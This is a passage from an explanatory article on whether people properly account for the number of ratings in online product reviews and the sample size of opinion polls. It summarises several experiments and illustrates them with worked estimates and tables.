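The *Journal of Consumer Research* also published comments by Itamar Simonson, by Russell Winer and Peter Fader, and by Robert Kozinets. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) responded in their paper *Star Wars*. One objection was that reviews often help consumers a great deal, because people combine them with other information and only a small minority consult *Consumer Reports*. This objection is a good reason not to dismiss reviews, but it doesn't explain why shoppers would trust a handful of ratings as much as hundreds.

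### Review counts as a sign of popularity

People can misuse the number of ratings as well as ignore it. Derek Powell, Jingqi Yu, Melissa DeWolf and Keith Holyoak (2017) showed people pairs of phone cases, each with an average rating and a number of reviews, and asked which they would buy. Participants routinely chose the case with more reviews, even when both had poor ratings.

To see why this is a mistake, suppose that two phone cases both average 2.9 stars, one from 25 reviews and the other from 150. The average rating for phone cases is about 3.7. Suppose also that the true averages of different cases have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and that individual ratings scatter around a case's true average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance of a single rating is then nine times the variance between cases (2.25 against 0.25), so knowing what a typical case is like is worth as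 much as nine ratings. With n reviews, the best estimate of a case's true average is

(n × average rating + 9 × 3.7)/(n + 9)

This is the formula for a judge whose first estimate counts as much as nine advisers. Here, the first estimate is 3.7 and the reviewers are the advisers.

| Average rating of both cases | Best estimate with 25 reviews | Best estimate with 150 reviews | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
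| 4.5 | 4.29 | 4.45 | 150 reviews |
| 3.7 | 3.70 | 3.70 | Neither |
| 2.9 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 25 reviews |

The case with 150 reviews is almost certainly poor, while the one with 25 is more likely to have been rated low by chance. The case with fewer reviews is the better of the two 72% of the time.

Among good products, the same reasoning favours the one with more reviews, sometimes even when its average is slightly lower. The best estimate is 4.27 for a case with 4.3 stars from 150 reviews, and 4.21 for one with 4.4 stars from 25 reviews. Someone who always prefers more reviews will therefore often be right about good products without understanding sample size, and only choices between poor products can show whether they understand it.

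Powell and his colleagues concluded that people treat the number of reviews as a sign of popularity, and count popularity in a product's favour whatever its rating. They also examined 15 million Amazon reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's number of reviews and its rating (Stanford News, 2017). Powell explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Favor Highly-Reviewed Products, Even When They Shouldn't* that participants should have been more certain that the popular case was bad.

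This is compatible with the finding that shoppers take little notice of the number of ratings, because a shopper can favor popular products without trusting an average more when it comes from more ratings. The preference for popularity would also be easier to see in Powell's experiments, where the two ratings never differed by more than 0.3 stars and participants had little else to go on.

### Later tests of the preference for popular products

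In *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited*, Heck, Seiling and Bröder repeated the experiment with 244 people, mostly German students, and allowed the ratings to differ by up to 1.8 stars. Each participant compared 75 pairs of phone cases, one with about 150 reviews and the other with about 25. When the ratings were equal, participants chose the case with more reviews over 80% of the time, whether the rating was high or low.

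This preference was weaker when ratings differed more. Heck and his colleagues used Powell's statistical model to identify the pairs in which the case with fewer reviews was the better choice. When the ratings in these pairs differed by at most 0.3 stars, participants chose the wrong case 70.5% of the time, similar to the 65.5% in the original research. Across the full range of differences, they chose the wrong case 38.5% of the time. Popularity therefore matters most when ratings are close and a mistake does the least harm.

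Participants also answered faster and more confidently when the same case had both the higher rating and more reviews. Heck and colleagues think people look for an option that all the information favors. The response times fit this explanation better than the idea that people find a badly rated bestseller implausible, because participants decided faster, not more slowly, as the popular case's rating fell further behind.

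The appeal of popular products may also come from a wish for safety. Tan, Basu and Savani (2023) showed some people graphs of highly variable rainfall or temperature, and others graphs with little variation. Those who saw more variation were more likely to choose popular options with lower ratings over less popular options with higher ones. Rainfall gives no information about a product's quality, so a calculation about sample size can't explain the difference. In another experiment, people who had seen high variation felt less anxious if they received the popular option.

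Some shoppers seem to use the number of reviews to judge how much to trust an average rating. The Baymard Institute, which studies how people use shopping websites, quotes a test participant who was wary of products with high ratings from few reviewers. But someone who prefers popular products could say the same thing.

### Sales, age and who leaves a review

Product ratings are more familiar to people than most laboratory advice, and researchers can compare what people say with what they buy. Heck and colleagues cite studies in which books and video games with more reviews sold better. The phone-case experiments involved no purchases, so these sales figures are evidence that people also prefer popular products outside the laboratory.

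Researchers cannot tell from sales figures whether reviews cause sales, because each sale also creates another potential reviewer. The American Marketing Association's *Why Retailers Should Rethink Their Online Review Strategy* (2018), which draws on research by Jared Watson, Anastasiya Pocheptsova Ghosh and Michael Trusov, notes that older products may have more reviews, so shoppers who choose by review count may buy them when a newer product would be better. It adds that people are more likely to buy a product with no reviews than one with bad reviews.

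Popularity could also be a sensible reason to choose a product. Heck and colleagues point out that other buyers may know more than the shopper does, in which case "bias" may be the wrong word. The Amazon data do not rule this out. Review counts in those data are unrelated to average ratings, but ratings are only loosely related to quality as *Consumer Reports* measures it, so review counts could contain some information about quality that ratings lack. Researchers would have to compare review counts directly with expert tests to find out.

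Reviewers are also not a random sample of buyers. Most ratings are either very good or very bad, possibly because people with moderate opinions don't bother to write reviews. If so, the average of 10,000 reviews would be a precise estimate of what reviewers think, but it could still be a poor estimate of what the next buyer will think. Shoppers who take little notice of the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 reviews may have this in mind or may not have thought about it, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

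An experiment could remove most of these complications by telling shoppers that a laboratory had surveyed 25 randomly chosen owners of one product and 150 of another, and that the products were equally new and had sold equally well. The number of owners surveyed would then indicate only how precise each average was.

### How much the size of a poll matters to people

Opinion polls come closer to this ideal because the pollster decides how many people to ask, so a poll of 10,000 people doesn't suggest a more popular candidate than a poll of 1,000 does. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of 1.96 standard errors, and 95% of random samples fall within that distance of the truth.

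Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025), in *Trust in Survey Results*, asked 1,761 people in the United States and Hungary to rate imaginary surveys from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 7 (completely trustworthy). Some read about surveys on tax relief for commuters, and others on whether immigration is good for the economy. Each person rated four descriptions, which varied in sample size and other details. The table shows how much each sample size raised the ratings compared with a sample of 100 people. The margins of error are for a result near 50%.

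| People surveyed | Margin of error | US, commuters | US, immigration | Hungary, commuters | Hungary, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | +0.69 | +0.55 | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | +1.17 | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.44 |

People trusted larger surveys more in both countries and on both topics. The American results were similar when the researchers counted only the first description each person saw, so participants took sample size into account even without comparing surveys of different sizes. Nobody can say what the right trust rating would be, but people seem to underestimate how quickly the benefit of a larger sample shrinks. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduces the margin of error by a third as many points as increasing it from 100 to 1,000, yet it raised trust by between half and three quarters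 as much.

Participants cared less about how the pollster had chosen the sample. Saying that the selection was random raised trust by at most 0.15 points, and calling the sample representative raised it by at most 0.09. These priorities could mislead people, because a random sample of 1,000 is usually much better evidence than 10,000 volunteers. But some participants may have assumed random selection when the description didn't mention it.

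People's own opinions mattered more than sample size. Americans rated surveys on immigration 1.4 points higher when the results matched their own view, but only 0.97 points higher when the sample was 10,000 people rather than 100. Sample size generally affected better educated participants more, but people who rated themselves as good with numbers paid no more attention to a survey's methods than others did.

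People may take less account of methods when they hear about a poll than when they read about it. Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, analysed three experiments from 1997 and 2000 in which interviewers described an imaginary poll to 2,098 people in Ohio. The descriptions varied the sample size (from 100 to 10,000), the sponsor, the polling organisation, the share of people who took part and how the pollster found them. In general, participants did not think the better polls were more accurate, except those who had both the education to judge the methods and a reason to examine them, such as having already heard a result they disagreed with. Because the researchers combined all five features into one measure of quality, this is weaker evidence about sample size than the results from the United States and Hungary.

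### Learning from polls

Experts doubt that the margin of error tells people how far to trust a poll. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny*, Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center calls it a "fatally flawed metric". It covers only the error from asking a random sample instead of everybody, and not, for example, the error that arises when supporters of one candidate are less willing to answer. It also applies only to the full sample. If a poll of 1,000 people includes 100 young adults, the margin is about 3 points for the full sample but about 10 for the young adults. The Pew Research Center advises readers to look at the trend across several polls, since two polls are rarely enough to measure a change in the race.

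In April 2020, researchers tested how 1,388 online workers in the United States learned from a series of polls about an imaginary election. Participants first saw 100 past results from similar districts, in which party A averaged either 50% or 67%. They then saw three polls of 1,000 people each, which put the party at 51%, 54% and 58%, in that order or the reverse. Before the first poll and after each one, they estimated the party's support and gave a range around their estimate.

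Participants moved their estimates most of the way to each new poll's result, but stayed much less certain than the sample size justified. They behaved as if each poll had surveyed about 110 people instead of 1,000, which would make the margin of error three times as large. This caution is partly reasonable, because real election polls miss by more than sampling error alone predicts.

The experiment could not show how participants would respond to a larger poll, because every poll was the same size. A voter who always counts 11% of the people polled would have given the same answers as one who takes full account of sample size but thinks polls also have an error of about 4.5 points that a larger sample can't reduce.

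| People polled | Margin of error from sampling | Margin for a voter who counts 11% of them | Margin for a voter who assumes a fixed extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±29.5 points | ±13.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±9.3 points | ±9.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±3.0 points | ±8.9 points |

Ratings of imaginary surveys suggest that most people care whether a poll asked 1,000 people or 10,000, though a voter who assumes a fixed error would hardly care. Trust ratings don't measure how far people would change an estimate.

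A second experiment, with 2,000 people shortly before the 2020 presidential election, used Democratic and Republican candidates and attributed the polls to Fox News or MSNBC. When the polls came from Fox News, Democrats treated a sample of 1,000 as if it were about 170 when the Democrat was ahead and about 90 when the Republican was. They also held on to their earlier beliefs much more firmly when their candidate was behind. Republicans showed no comparable difference. After three Fox News polls, the last of which put the Democrat at 58%, Democrats expected 57% and Republicans 54%, although both groups had seen the same results and sample sizes.
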